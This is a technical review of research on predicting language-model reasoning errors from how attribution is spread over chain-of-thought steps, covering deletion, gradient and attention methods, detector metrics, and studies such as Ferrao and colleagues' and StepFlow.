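# Predicting reasoning errors from attribution patterns in language models

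## What is being predicted, and from what?

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much each part of that reasoning influences the answer, and some report that the pattern of influence differs between right and wrong answers. If the difference is reliable, people could use it to flag likely mistakes without knowing the correct answer. Most of this work has used math problems and fairly small models with public weights.

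A school word problem is enough to show the idea. Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Counts?*, use this one: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans with 3 balls in each, so how many does he have now? Suppose a model solves it twice, once correctly and once not, and some method scores how much each line contributed to the answer. (The scores below are illustrative, not measured.)

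| | Right trace | Influence on "11" | Wrong trace | Influence on "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Roger starts with 5 balls. | 0.20 | Roger starts with 5 balls. | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | Two cans of 3 make 6 balls. | 0.30 | Two cans of 3 make 6 balls. | 0.05 |
| Step 3 | 5 + 6 = 11. | 0.50 | 5 + 2 = 7. | 0.90 |
| Answer | 11 | | 7 | |

In the right trace, the last line uses both the 5 and the 6, so some of the influence goes back to the lines that supplied them. In the wrong trace, the model works out the 6 but never uses it, so almost all the influence falls on the last line. An attribution-based detector would use only the columns of scores, without redoing the sum. It would rate the wrong trace as more suspect because 0.90 of the influence falls on the last line.

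The three numbered lines are a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A *step* is one unit of this reasoning, usually a sentence or a line, and a *trace* is a complete chain of thought with its final answer. The boundaries between steps are partly the researcher's choice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning at blank lines, which gives from dozens to more than a thousand steps per trace.

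*Attribution* is a score for how much an earlier piece of text, or an internal component of the model, contributed to an output. For example, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deletes a step and records how much less probable the later text becomes. Doing this for every pair of steps gives a matrix in which each entry is the influence of one step on a later one. The table above holds only the part of such a matrix that concerns the answer. The full matrix would also show how much step 3 depends on step 2, which is where the tennis-ball error happens.

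Attention weights take less computation to obtain, because the model calculates them as it runs. Language models process text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and they contain many attention heads, components that each mix information from earlier tokens into the current one. An *attention weight* is the share of that mix that one head gives to one earlier token, and a head's weights for any one current token add up to one. A large weight is weak evidence of influence, because the information it brings in may make no difference to the output. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each weight by a measure of how sensitive the output is to a small change in that weight.

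*Attribution shape* is how the attribution is spread over the steps, regardless of their content. The correct trace above has the shape 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, and the incorrect one has the shape 0.05, 0.05, 0.90.

### Influence and content

Someone who reads a trace judges what the steps claim. Attribution shape leaves that out, and steps that read alike can affect the answer differently. Du and colleagues give an example from a competition geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A. Both read like routine self-checks. The researchers had the model continue many times from before and after each step, and measured how often it reached its original final answer, which was correct. The check on the setup didn't change this rate, but the check on point A found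 a sign error and raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

Conversely, a step can read well and be wrong only in its dependence on earlier steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic school problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, the number of salivary glands in a manatee equals the number of manatees in a salt marsh. A step that should add the glands but adds the manatees instead reaches the correct total from the wrong quantity. The program marks this step as invalid even though its arithmetic is correct.

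Most existing error signals would miss this. *ARBOR* (2026) reviews signals for repetition, overthinking and wrong steps, and concludes that none of them records how a step depends on earlier steps. Attribution tries to record this, but it gives the dependence the model had, which may not be the dependence the problem requires. A score can show that a step drew on the manatee count, but not that it should have drawn on the glands. A detector that uses shape alone therefore assumes that bad dependence tends to have a recognisable form.

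### Three things to predict

In most of these studies, the detector runs after the model has given its answer, and "before checking" means that the detector has no reference answer to compare it with. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, though their detector reads the model's internal activations rather than attribution. They had a model solve 100 mathematics problems with known answers, marked each trace right or wrong, and trained the detector on the marked traces. The detector then scored traces for 200 other problems from the activations alone, and the researchers needed the reference answers to those problems only to grade it. Someone therefore still has to check answers to other problems in advance. Even an untrained rule, such as flagging any trace with more than 0.8 of its attribution on the last step, needs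 a few checked examples to show that 0.8 is a sensible cut-off.

Studies also differ in what they predict, and a good result on one target does not carry over to the others.

The most common target is **whether the final answer is wrong**, because labels are easy to produce by comparing the answer with a reference. These labels are still imperfect. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make the comparison, and the model agreed with human annotators between 90.9% and 94.8% of the time on three sets of mathematics problems.

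**Is this step wrong?** This target is harder to define. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), which equals 147. The model computed 5 + 9 = 14, then 7 × 14 = 98, then 98 + 7 = 105. The second step is wrong, even though its arithmetic is correct, because the model should have added the 7 before multiplying. The third step's arithmetic is also correct, but it builds on the second step's mistake. When human annotators labelled such traces, most of their disagreements were about steps after a first mistake, so Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first wrong one.

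A model can make a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then continues with 13 without acknowledging the error. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues set, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, and over half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested a much stronger model on competition problems, and a panel of language models flagged 4.86 defects per trace when the answer was wrong and 0.99 when it was right. A detector trained on whether the final answer is correct learns to pass all of the flawed traces that end in a right answer.

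**Will this unfinished trace fail?** The detector has only the first part of the trace, before the model has reached an answer. Predicting failure at this stage can save effort. The method in *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) scores a trace at a fixed checkpoint and flags it for early termination or a closer look if it seems likely to fail. An early error makes a wrong final answer more likely, but not certain. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compares the answer a model would give after only its first step with its final answer, and finds that final accuracy is 40% lower on average when the early answer is wrong.

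Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of "on course to fail" in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a tiny model on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and may back out of dead ends. At each point they recorded whether the target was still reachable by going forward, and separately whether the finished trace was correct. These can differ because the model may miss a solution that is one move away, or back out of a dead end and solve the puzzle. Predictions of the final outcome from the model's activations were better than chance early on and reached an AUROC (explained below) of about 0.94 by the end.

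Seeing more of the trace does not always improve prediction much. Afzal and colleagues predicted success from activations before the model had written any tokens, with 60% to 76.4% accuracy depending on the model and the problem set. For Llama 3.1 8B on olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% at the start and 75.9% with the whole trace, which suggests that much of what their classifier picked up concerned the question and not the reasoning. Attribution over steps cannot be used before the model starts writing, since there are no steps yet.

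### How to score a detector

An error detector gives each trace or step a score that is meant to be higher when the trace or step is wrong. The usual measure of its quality is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random wrong case scores above a random right one. Suppose that two wrong traces score 0.8 and 0.6, and three right ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one right trace, only the pair scoring 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

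AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. The *false positive rate at 95% recall* is the share of correct cases that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors, so lower is better. With only two wrong traces, catching 95% means catching both, so the threshold has to drop to 0.6. The detector then also flags one of the three right traces, the one scored 0.7, for a false positive rate of 33%.

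Plain accuracy is very misleading when errors are rare. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, only 0.2% of the steps in logic problems were wrong, 1.2% in arithmetic, and 6.6% in GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems. A detector that labels every step correct is 99.8% accurate on the logic problems but catches no errors. Accuracy also misleads when failures are common. Llama 3.1 8B solved 22% of the olympiad problems that Afzal and colleagues drew on, so a rule that always predicts failure would have been right 78% of the time, better than their classifier's 76.4%. They avoided this problem by balancing the data, with half successes and half failures, so that guessing scores 50%.

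Rare errors also make a decent detector less useful, because most of its flags can be false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic steps, with a false positive rate of 37% at 95% recall. If 120 of 10,000 such steps are wrong, the detector catches 114 of them at that threshold but also flags about 3,700 correct steps, so roughly 3 in 100 flags point to a real error. The same false positive rate would be much less of a problem for final answers on GSM8K, where the model got about a quarter wrong.

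### Why there might be a signal

A model that loses track of its earlier results may have little to build on except what it has just written, and attribution should show this. Xu and colleagues describe this pattern in wrong traces, where the model "attends mainly to what it just wrote" in its early layers. *From Stories to Features* (2026) provides some independent support. In that study, the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model matched the concept "keeping track of intermediate results" more strongly in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

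However, heavy attribution to the last step can be harmless. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that smaller models tend to copy a stated answer line even when the correct steps above it contradict it, so concentration at the end may reflect the layout of the trace more than the quality of the reasoning. A trace can also have a sound-looking attribution pattern but start from a false premise. If the model misreads the problem and puts 4 balls in each can, it gets 2 × 4 = 8 and then 5 + 8 = 13. Each line uses the earlier ones correctly, so the attribution could look the same as in the trace that ends in 11.

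## How is the influence of a reasoning step measured?

The most direct way to test whether an answer depended on a step is to delete the step and check whether the model still gives that answer. This takes many runs of the model, so researchers also use substitutes based on gradients or attention weights, which need less computation. The methods often identify different steps as important. All the methods below score pieces of text, whereas Zhao and colleagues trace influence between features inside the model.

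Researchers usually measure how much computation a method needs by counting passes through the model. A *forward pass* is one run of the model over a given text, which yields the probability of every token in it. A *backward pass* works back from an output to compute its gradients, which takes extra time and memory.

### Deleting steps

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to know which sentences of a document had led a model to make a statement. Ferrao and colleagues later applied their method to the steps of a chain of thought. It deletes a random set of steps, about half of them on average, and records how probable the original answer still is. After a few dozen rounds it fits a linear formula to the results:

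logit *P*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

- *n* is the number of steps.
- *v*ᵢ is 1 if step *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *v* is the whole list of ones and zeros.
- *P*(*v*) is the probability of the original answer given only the steps that are present.
- logit *p* means log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It stretches probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line, where a linear formula fits better.
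- *b* is a constant.
- *w*ᵢ is the attribution score of step *i*.

Suppose the probability of "11" in the tennis-ball problem is 0.95 with all three lines present and 0.60 without the third. The logit falls from 2.94 to 0.41, so the third line scores about 2.5.

The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|), where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes the scores of unimportant steps to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of deletions low. In one example, 32 deletions, each needing one forward pass, were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

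ContextCite scores the steps for one target at a time, such as the answer. AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, scores every pair of steps. It has one equation for each step *t*:

log *P*(step *t*) ≈ *γ*ₜ + Σₛ *α*ₛₜ *x*ₛ + Σᵣ *β*ᵣₜ *y*ᵣ

Here *x*ₛ is 1 if sentence *s* of the question is present and 0 otherwise, and *y*ᵣ is the same for an earlier step *r*. The scores are *α*ₛₜ and *β*ᵣₜ, and *γ*ₜ is a constant. In practice, Wei and colleagues average the log probability over the tokens of step *t* so that long steps do not get larger values. They call these structural equations because each one describes how a step depends on what came before. One forward pass with one sentence or step missing gives new probabilities for all later steps, so a question of *S* sentences and an output of *T* steps need only *S* + *T* passes.

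By default, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, so *β*ᵣₜ is the fall in log probability when step *r* is missing. This method can miss the influence of redundant steps. If two lines both state that the cans hold 6 balls, deleting either one changes little, so both score close to zero. ContextCite's random deletions remove both lines about a quarter of the time, so each gets some credit.

### Gradients

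Gradient saliency measures the effect of a very small change instead of a deletion. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the answer's log probability changes as each number changes. A step's score is the sum of the sizes of these gradients over its tokens. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every step. But a model's response to a tiny change may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole sentence. In the ContextCite tests, the deletion method with 32 passes consistently matched or beat gradients.

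Xu and colleagues combine gradients with attention. For one layer of the model, the influence of an earlier token *k* on token *t* is:

*I*(*t*, *k*) = (1/*H*) Σₕ | *A*ₕ(*t*, *k*) × ∂*L*ₜ/∂*A*ₕ(*t*, *k*) |

- *H* is the number of attention heads in the layer, and the sum runs over them.
- *A*ₕ(*t*, *k*) is the attention weight that head *h* gives to token *k* at token *t*.
- *L*ₜ is the loss at token *t*, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to that token.
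- ∂*L*ₜ/∂*A*ₕ(*t*, *k*) is the rate at which the loss changes as the attention weight changes.

The absolute value stops positive and negative influences from cancelling, but it also hides whether token *k* made token *t* more or less likely.

Xu and colleagues then rescale the scores so that each token's influences sum to one. To get the influence of one step on another, they average the rescaled scores over all pairs of tokens from the two steps. This gives a step-to-step map for each layer, and averaging over layers gives a single map. The full map requires a lot of compute because each token has its own loss and needs its own backward pass.

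### Do attention weights explain anything?

Attention weights on their own are the cheapest measure, but researchers have argued since 2019 over whether they explain a model's output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models on a range of language tasks and found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found that very different weights could produce the same prediction, which makes it hard to treat the original weights as the reason for it. According to a survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found in a similar study that setting the largest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, although tokens with the largest weights still tended to matter more than those with the smallest.

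Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model and not just swap its attention weights. They trained models to produce alternative attention patterns and found some, but these performed poorly as fixed weights in a diagnostic test, which suggests that the original patterns held useful information. They also found that equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some datasets. Attention was not essential for those tasks, so the tasks are poor tests of whether attention explains anything.

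*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the early experiments mostly used models that classify text rather than generate it. Their results may therefore not carry over to chains of thought.

A more practical test for models that generate text is whether attention weights predict the effect of deleting part of the input. In the ContextCite study, attention averaged over all heads did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) attribute much of the problem to the averaging. When they asked a model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, one head attended strongly to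 the three field-goal distances, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

Their method, AT2, therefore fits one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of deletions. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, attributing its responses to its earlier thoughts. AT2 beat both averaged attention and gradients, and did about as well as fitting a new deletion model for every example. This is probably the best reply to the sceptics so far, because it shows that attention weights contain enough information to estimate influence, although deletion experiments were needed to learn which heads to rely on.

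### Rewriting the rest of the trace

After a step is deleted, the later steps remain and may repeat what it said. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having the model write the rest of the trace again, as in the geometry example from Du and colleagues. They compare the final answers of 100 continuations that start just before a sentence with those of 100 that start just after it. They exclude continuations that begin with a sentence similar in meaning to the original, since these show little about what happens without that sentence.

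Bogdan and Macar give the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. In its thirteenth sentence it suggests converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to the right answer. When the model wrote something different at that point, its final answer was usually wrong.

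The same paper describes two methods that take less computation. *Attention suppression* leaves the text unchanged but blocks all attention to one sentence, and measures how much the predictions of later tokens change. The other method finds *receiver heads*, attention heads that attend mostly to a few earlier sentences, and scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from them.

The traces in this study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For a trace of that size, the costs are roughly as follows.

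| Method | Approximate cost | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 or more forward passes | Steps for one target |
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Steps for one target |
| Attention times gradient | 4,200 backward passes | All pairs of steps |
| Averaged attention | Almost nothing, if the weights were saved | All pairs of steps |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after training that costs about 64,000 | Steps for one target |
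| Resampling | 14,400 new continuations | Effect of each step on the answer |
| Attention suppression | 144 forward passes | All pairs of steps |
| AttriCoT | 144 forward passes, plus one per sentence of the question | All pairs of steps |

### Direct and indirect influence

Most of these methods keep the later text fixed, so they mainly measure direct influence. If someone deletes "Roger starts with 5 balls" from the correct tennis-ball trace, the line "5 + 6 = 11" is still there, and the model can copy the answer from it. The first line therefore gets a low score, even though the third line was derived from it. Resampling also captures indirect influence, because changing an early step can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

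The choice of measurement method affects which steps seem important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. When they let it continue to the end, planning and backtracking sentences mattered more than calculations because they determine which calculations come next.

Another way to include indirect influence is to trace it through the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) builds a network of influences between pieces of text and adds up the contributions along every path. This made attributions to the prompt more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%.

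Path totals can reveal a problem that direct scores do not show. Suppose the correct tennis-ball trace had direct scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the same as the wrong one. If its last line drew equally on the first two, the total influence of step 2 would be 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.50. In the wrong trace, the last line does not use the 6 balls from step 2, so that step's total stays at 0.05.

The best evidence on how much direct scores miss comes from conversations with AI agents. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim back to the turns it came from. In one airline conversation, the agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single round of attribution points to the message confirming the cancellation, which has nothing to do with insurance. Tokengeist repeats the attribution on each turn it finds, tracing the claim through an earlier decision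 about eligibility to the customer's statement that the reason for cancelling was medical.

On a set of airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average, with scores computed from averaged attention or AT2. A single round did well for claims that depended on only one earlier turn.

These results concern conversations, not chains of thought. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample. Repeated tracing also raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77% for a scorer that only compared the meanings of sentences, without using a model's internals. The test therefore shows where information came from in the text, which may not be what caused the model to write the claim. Still, a single round of attribution can stop too early, and this may also matter for chains of thought, since they too pass results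 from one step to the next.

### How faithful are the scores?

An attribution is *faithful* if the steps it ranks highest are the ones that affect the output most. Wei and colleagues tested this by deleting the top-ranked step, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier steps, recording each time how far the log probability of the later step fell. A better ranking gives a larger area under the resulting curve. The table shows the results on GSM8K, with the best version of each competing method.

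| Model | AttriCoT | Attention suppression | Asking a language model | Cutting attention in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 231 | 196 | 136 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 217 | 182 | 154 | 111 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen3 8B | 139 | 123 | 62 | 66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 167 | 161 | 72 | 58 |

Attention suppression here is adapted from the Thought Anchors method. Across five datasets and four models, it beat AttriCoT only once, and narrowly. Asking language models to rank the steps produced much worse rankings, even when the model had written the reasoning itself.

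The test favours AttriCoT because it measures the fall in log probability after a deletion, which is almost exactly what AttriCoT estimates. Attention suppression detects any change in the model's predictions, including changes that leave the original step just as likely. The test also covers only direct influence, so it can't show which method is best at finding steps that matter indirectly.

The Thought Anchors methods do not agree closely with each other either. Bogdan and colleagues compared the pairwise scores from suppression and resampling and found an average rank correlation of only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect influence. The researchers consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. But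 switching from one method to the other would often change the ranking.

### From scores to a detector

A detector needs to reduce a trace's scores to a few numbers that describe their shape. Consider two traces of four steps, with scores rescaled to sum to one:

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Last-step share | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.96 | 0.51 |
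| Slope | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The *last-step share* is the fraction of the total that falls on the step just before the answer.

*Normalised entropy* measures how evenly the attribution is spread across steps. It is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ divided by log *n*, where *p*ᵢ is step *i*'s share of the attribution and *n* is the number of steps. It is 1 when all shares are equal and 0 when one step has all the attribution. The normalised entropy is 1.33 / 1.39 = 0.96 for trace A and 0.71 / 1.39 = 0.51 for trace B.

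The *slope* is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the shares, with the first step at position 0 and the last at position 1. A positive slope means later steps tend to have larger shares.

Entropy alone can't distinguish a trace that relies on its last step from one that relies on its first. If trace B's shares ran in the opposite order, its entropy would still be 0.51, but its last-step share would be 0.05 and its slope would be −0.69.

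Small choices in the calculation also change the numbers. Suppose a trace has a 40-token step followed by a 10-token step, and each receives half of the attention. Adding up the attention over tokens, as AT2 does, gives the last step a share of 0.5. Averaging it per token, as Xu and colleagues do, gives 0.8, because the last step is shorter. Researchers also have to decide whether the question counts as a step and what to do with negative scores. They therefore can't simply reuse one method's threshold with another. Similarly, a difference between right and wrong answers under ContextCite does not imply the same difference in attention weights.

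However, a detector does not need faithful scores. If attention to the last step is reliably higher in wrong traces, a detector can use it to flag errors, even if attention is no guide to how the model reached its answer. Perfectly faithful scores, on the other hand, are useless for detection if they follow the same pattern in right and wrong traces. Wei and colleagues did not test whether AttriCoT's scores differ between right and wrong answers, and left that for later work.

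Faithfulness matters more when a detector is used outside the setting where it was tested. A pattern with no known connection to how the model works may disappear with a different model or prompt, and averaged attention varied a great deal between Llama and Phi. Faithfulness also matters when a person wants to know which step to check. The ContextCite study gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model judged its own answers substantially better than when it saw the whole document. This check used the content of the sentences as well as their scores.

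## Do wrong answers rest more heavily on the last steps?

Two studies report that models draw more on recent text when their answers are wrong than when they are right. Neither shows that the difference is consistent enough to detect errors. Ferrao and colleagues found this difference in three of five languages with one small model. Xu and colleagues found a related pattern in larger models trained to reason at length, but did not test whether it could identify wrong traces.

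### Five languages and one small model

Ferrao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model, the same 250 school word problems in each of five languages. The prompt included eight worked examples, and software restricted the output to a fixed layout of an introductory line, one to eight steps, and the answer. They discarded traces that did not fit this layout and used ContextCite to score the steps in the rest, with 32 random deletions per trace.

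In every language, the step just before the answer had the highest score more often than any other step. To compare right and wrong answers, the researchers pooled the steps of all traces in each language, then fitted one slope to the scores from right answers and another to those from wrong answers.

| Language | Accuracy | Traces that fit the layout | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers | Wrong compared with right |
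|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 54% | 5.24 | 6.54 | +25% |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 64% | 9.31 | 12.73 | +37% |
| German | 37.6% | 74% | 4.98 | 5.27 | +6% |
| French | 48.8% | 92% | 4.59 | 4.47 | −3% |
| Chinese | 35.2% | 98% | 4.96 | 4.44 | −10% |

The paper's abstract says that the scores overemphasise the final step "particularly in incorrect generations". This holds in English, Bengali and German, but not in French or Chinese. The German difference is also smaller than the opposite difference in Chinese, which the paper treats as negligible. Without margins of error for the slopes, it is hard to tell whether either difference is more than noise.

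The gap is largest in Bengali, where the data are weakest. Accuracy was 3.6%, or nine right answers, so the slope for right answers comes from at most nine traces. Bengali traces also averaged only 1.04 steps. The formula that places each step between 0 and 1 divides by the number of steps minus one, so it can't be applied to a trace with one step. The slopes must therefore come from the few longer traces, unless the introductory line counts as a step. In that case, they mostly compare one real step with that stock introduction.

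In English, only about 135 of the 250 traces fit the layout, but the model answered 148 problems correctly, so the analysis left out at least 13 correct answers. The missing traces are not a random sample, because some hit the 256-token limit and others gave the answer inside a step instead of on its own line. The three languages that support the claim also lost the most traces, while the two with nearly complete data show the opposite pattern. With only five languages, this could be a coincidence, but the English result may not hold if all the traces are included.

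### Steeper, or just larger?

The slopes also depend on both the shape of the attribution and the size of the scores, because Ferrao and colleagues fitted them to raw scores. Suppose one trace has scores of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and another has 2, 3 and 5. Both have the attribution shape 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, but their slopes are 1.5 and 3. A figure caption describes the scores as "out of 1", but slopes between 4 and 13 are too steep for scores in that range.

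A trace's ContextCite scores add up to roughly the amount by which its steps together raise the logit of the answer. This total is large when the model would rarely give that answer from the question alone, which may be true of many wrong answers. Wrong answers could then have steeper slopes just because the whole trace mattered more, even if the last step's share of the total were no larger. Dividing each trace's scores by their total would separate this effect from heavier reliance on the last step. Differences in trace length can also change a pooled slope.

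A reasoning version of the same model, trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, gave very different results. The slopes were 1.66 for right answers and 1.77 for wrong ones in English, and 1.23 and 1.51 in Chinese. In Chinese, the final step had the highest score in only 42% of traces, down from 81%. Ferrao and colleagues take this as a sign of more holistic reasoning. A more mundane explanation is that the English traces now had about 6 steps instead of 3.5, so a deleted step's content was more likely to be repeated elsewhere.

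A threshold chosen for one of these models would be useless for the other, because the slope for wrong English answers in the reasoning version is about a third of the slope for right answers in the original.

The researchers also computed gradient saliency for eight problems each in English, French and German. The last step again had the most influence, even after they negated a sentence in the question or added an irrelevant one. But eight problems per language are too few to compare right and wrong answers, and the model got all eight unaltered French problems right.

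Ferrao and colleagues did not try to predict whether any single answer was wrong. Each slope pools many traces, so two groups can have different slopes even if their individual traces overlap almost completely. The study is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis about last-step share, but it provides little evidence of how well a detector would work.

### Reasoning models that lose sight of earlier steps

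Xu and colleagues studied models that write a long chain of thought and then a summary with the answer. They compared right and wrong traces for the same prompts, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain the differences between them. They also looked separately at each of the stacked layers through which a model processes text, and they call the bottom quarter shallow and the top quarter deep.

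They describe two patterns in wrong traces:

- **Shallow Lock-in.** In shallow layers, each step draws mostly on itself and its immediate neighbours, and very little on the question or the early steps. In right traces, the influence is spread over several steps and the question.
- **Deep Decay.** In deep layers, the influence of the chain of thought weakens in all traces, but faster in wrong ones. The summary then draws mainly on itself and the last few steps.

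Two numbers per layer measure these patterns:

*I*_T = (1/*K*) Σᵢ *M*(*i*, *i*)  and  *I*_S = *M*(*S*, *S*)

- *K* is the number of steps in the chain of thought, and the sum runs over them.
- *M*(*i*, *i*) is the average influence of the tokens in step *i* on the tokens in the same step, from the attention-times-gradient scores.
- *S* is the summary, so *M*(*S*, *S*) is the average influence of the summary on itself.

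The researchers plotted *I*_T and *I*_S for three models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview from Alibaba's Qwen team, and R1-Distill-32B, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In wrong traces, *I*_T was higher in the shallow layers and fell faster with depth than in correct traces, while *I*_S rose earlier and higher.

*I*_T measures how much each step draws on its own text, wherever the step falls in the trace, so it could be high even if the answer drew equally on all the steps. *I*_S concerns the summary, which comes after the last reasoning step. Neither number measures last-step share, so the study supports the broader idea that wrong traces depend more on nearby text but does not replicate Ferrao and colleagues' result.

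*I*_T also depends on step length. If every token in a step drew only on that step, *M*(*i*, *i*) would be 0.1 for a step of 10 tokens and 0.025 for a step of 40. Shorter steps in wrong traces would therefore raise *I*_T even if the model drew on its earlier work as much as in correct traces.

Xu and colleagues write that the patterns "reliably separate incorrect from correct traces", but their evidence is average curves and example maps. They report no AUROC, false positive rate or other detection score for individual traces in the main text or appendices.

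### Does restoring the flow fix the answers?

Xu and colleagues tried to prevent errors rather than detect them. Their two-part method, StepFlow, changes the model's computation while it generates text, without retraining it.

In the shallow layers, *Odds-Equal Bridge* guarantees a minimum share of attention to earlier context, usually about 15%. This context is the question while the model writes its chain of thought, and the chain of thought while it writes the summary. If the question receives 5% of a head's attention, the method raises this to 15% and takes the extra 10 points from the chain of thought.

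In the deep layers, *Step Momentum Injection* averages the information that attention could read from the previous step, multiplies the average by 0.06, and adds the result to the model's internal state at the first token of the new step.

The largest gain in mathematics was on AIME25, the 30 problems of a 2025 American high-school competition. R1-Distill-32B's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7%, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. On the 2024 problems, its accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. The table gives the average for both years and the resources some alternatives require.

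| Method | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1× | 63.8% |
| Longer chains of thought | about 1.35× | 65.0% |
| StepFlow | about 1.35× | 70.6% |
| Voting over 2 traces | about 2× | 66.5% |
| Voting over 4 traces | about 4× | 68.5% |
| Voting over 8 traces | about 8× | 70.2% |

StepFlow matched eight-trace voting with about a sixth of the compute. It also improved the other models, and it raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on programming problems from 70.0% to 79.5%.

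These gains are useful, but they don't establish that the saliency patterns cause errors. Xu and colleagues call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved". Their best evidence is probably a test on graduate-level science questions, where StepFlow raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 65.2% to 70.3%. With random boundaries between steps instead of the real ones, accuracy rose only to 66.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the real boundaries, so a general boost to attention would not explain it.

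They also classified the original model's errors on the competition problems that StepFlow fixed. In 72% of these problems, the model had dropped a premise or failed to carry an intermediate result forward. In one problem, the model correctly calculated a term of 36 sin θ but left it out of the sum, and answered 593 instead of 540. With StepFlow, it kept the term. Only 10% to 14% of the fixed problems involved a wrong approach from the start.

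StepFlow seems to work by restoring lost information, but the percentages cover only the problems it fixed. If most of the models' errors involved lost information anyway, any helpful method might produce similar percentages. StepFlow's design also only partly fits this explanation. While the model is reasoning, Odds-Equal Bridge protects attention to the question but not to earlier steps, and Step Momentum Injection carries over information only from the previous step.

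One of the published examples is also faulty. The question asks for the ratio of two planets' temperatures. With StepFlow, the model calculates 0.833 but chooses option B (about 0.75) instead of option C (about 0.83), and the paper marks B as correct.

Even proof that StepFlow repairs reasoning would not show that the patterns are good for detecting errors. StepFlow could raise accuracy as long as more attention to earlier context helps on average, even if many correct traces show the same patterns.

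### A model that looked in the right place and still erred

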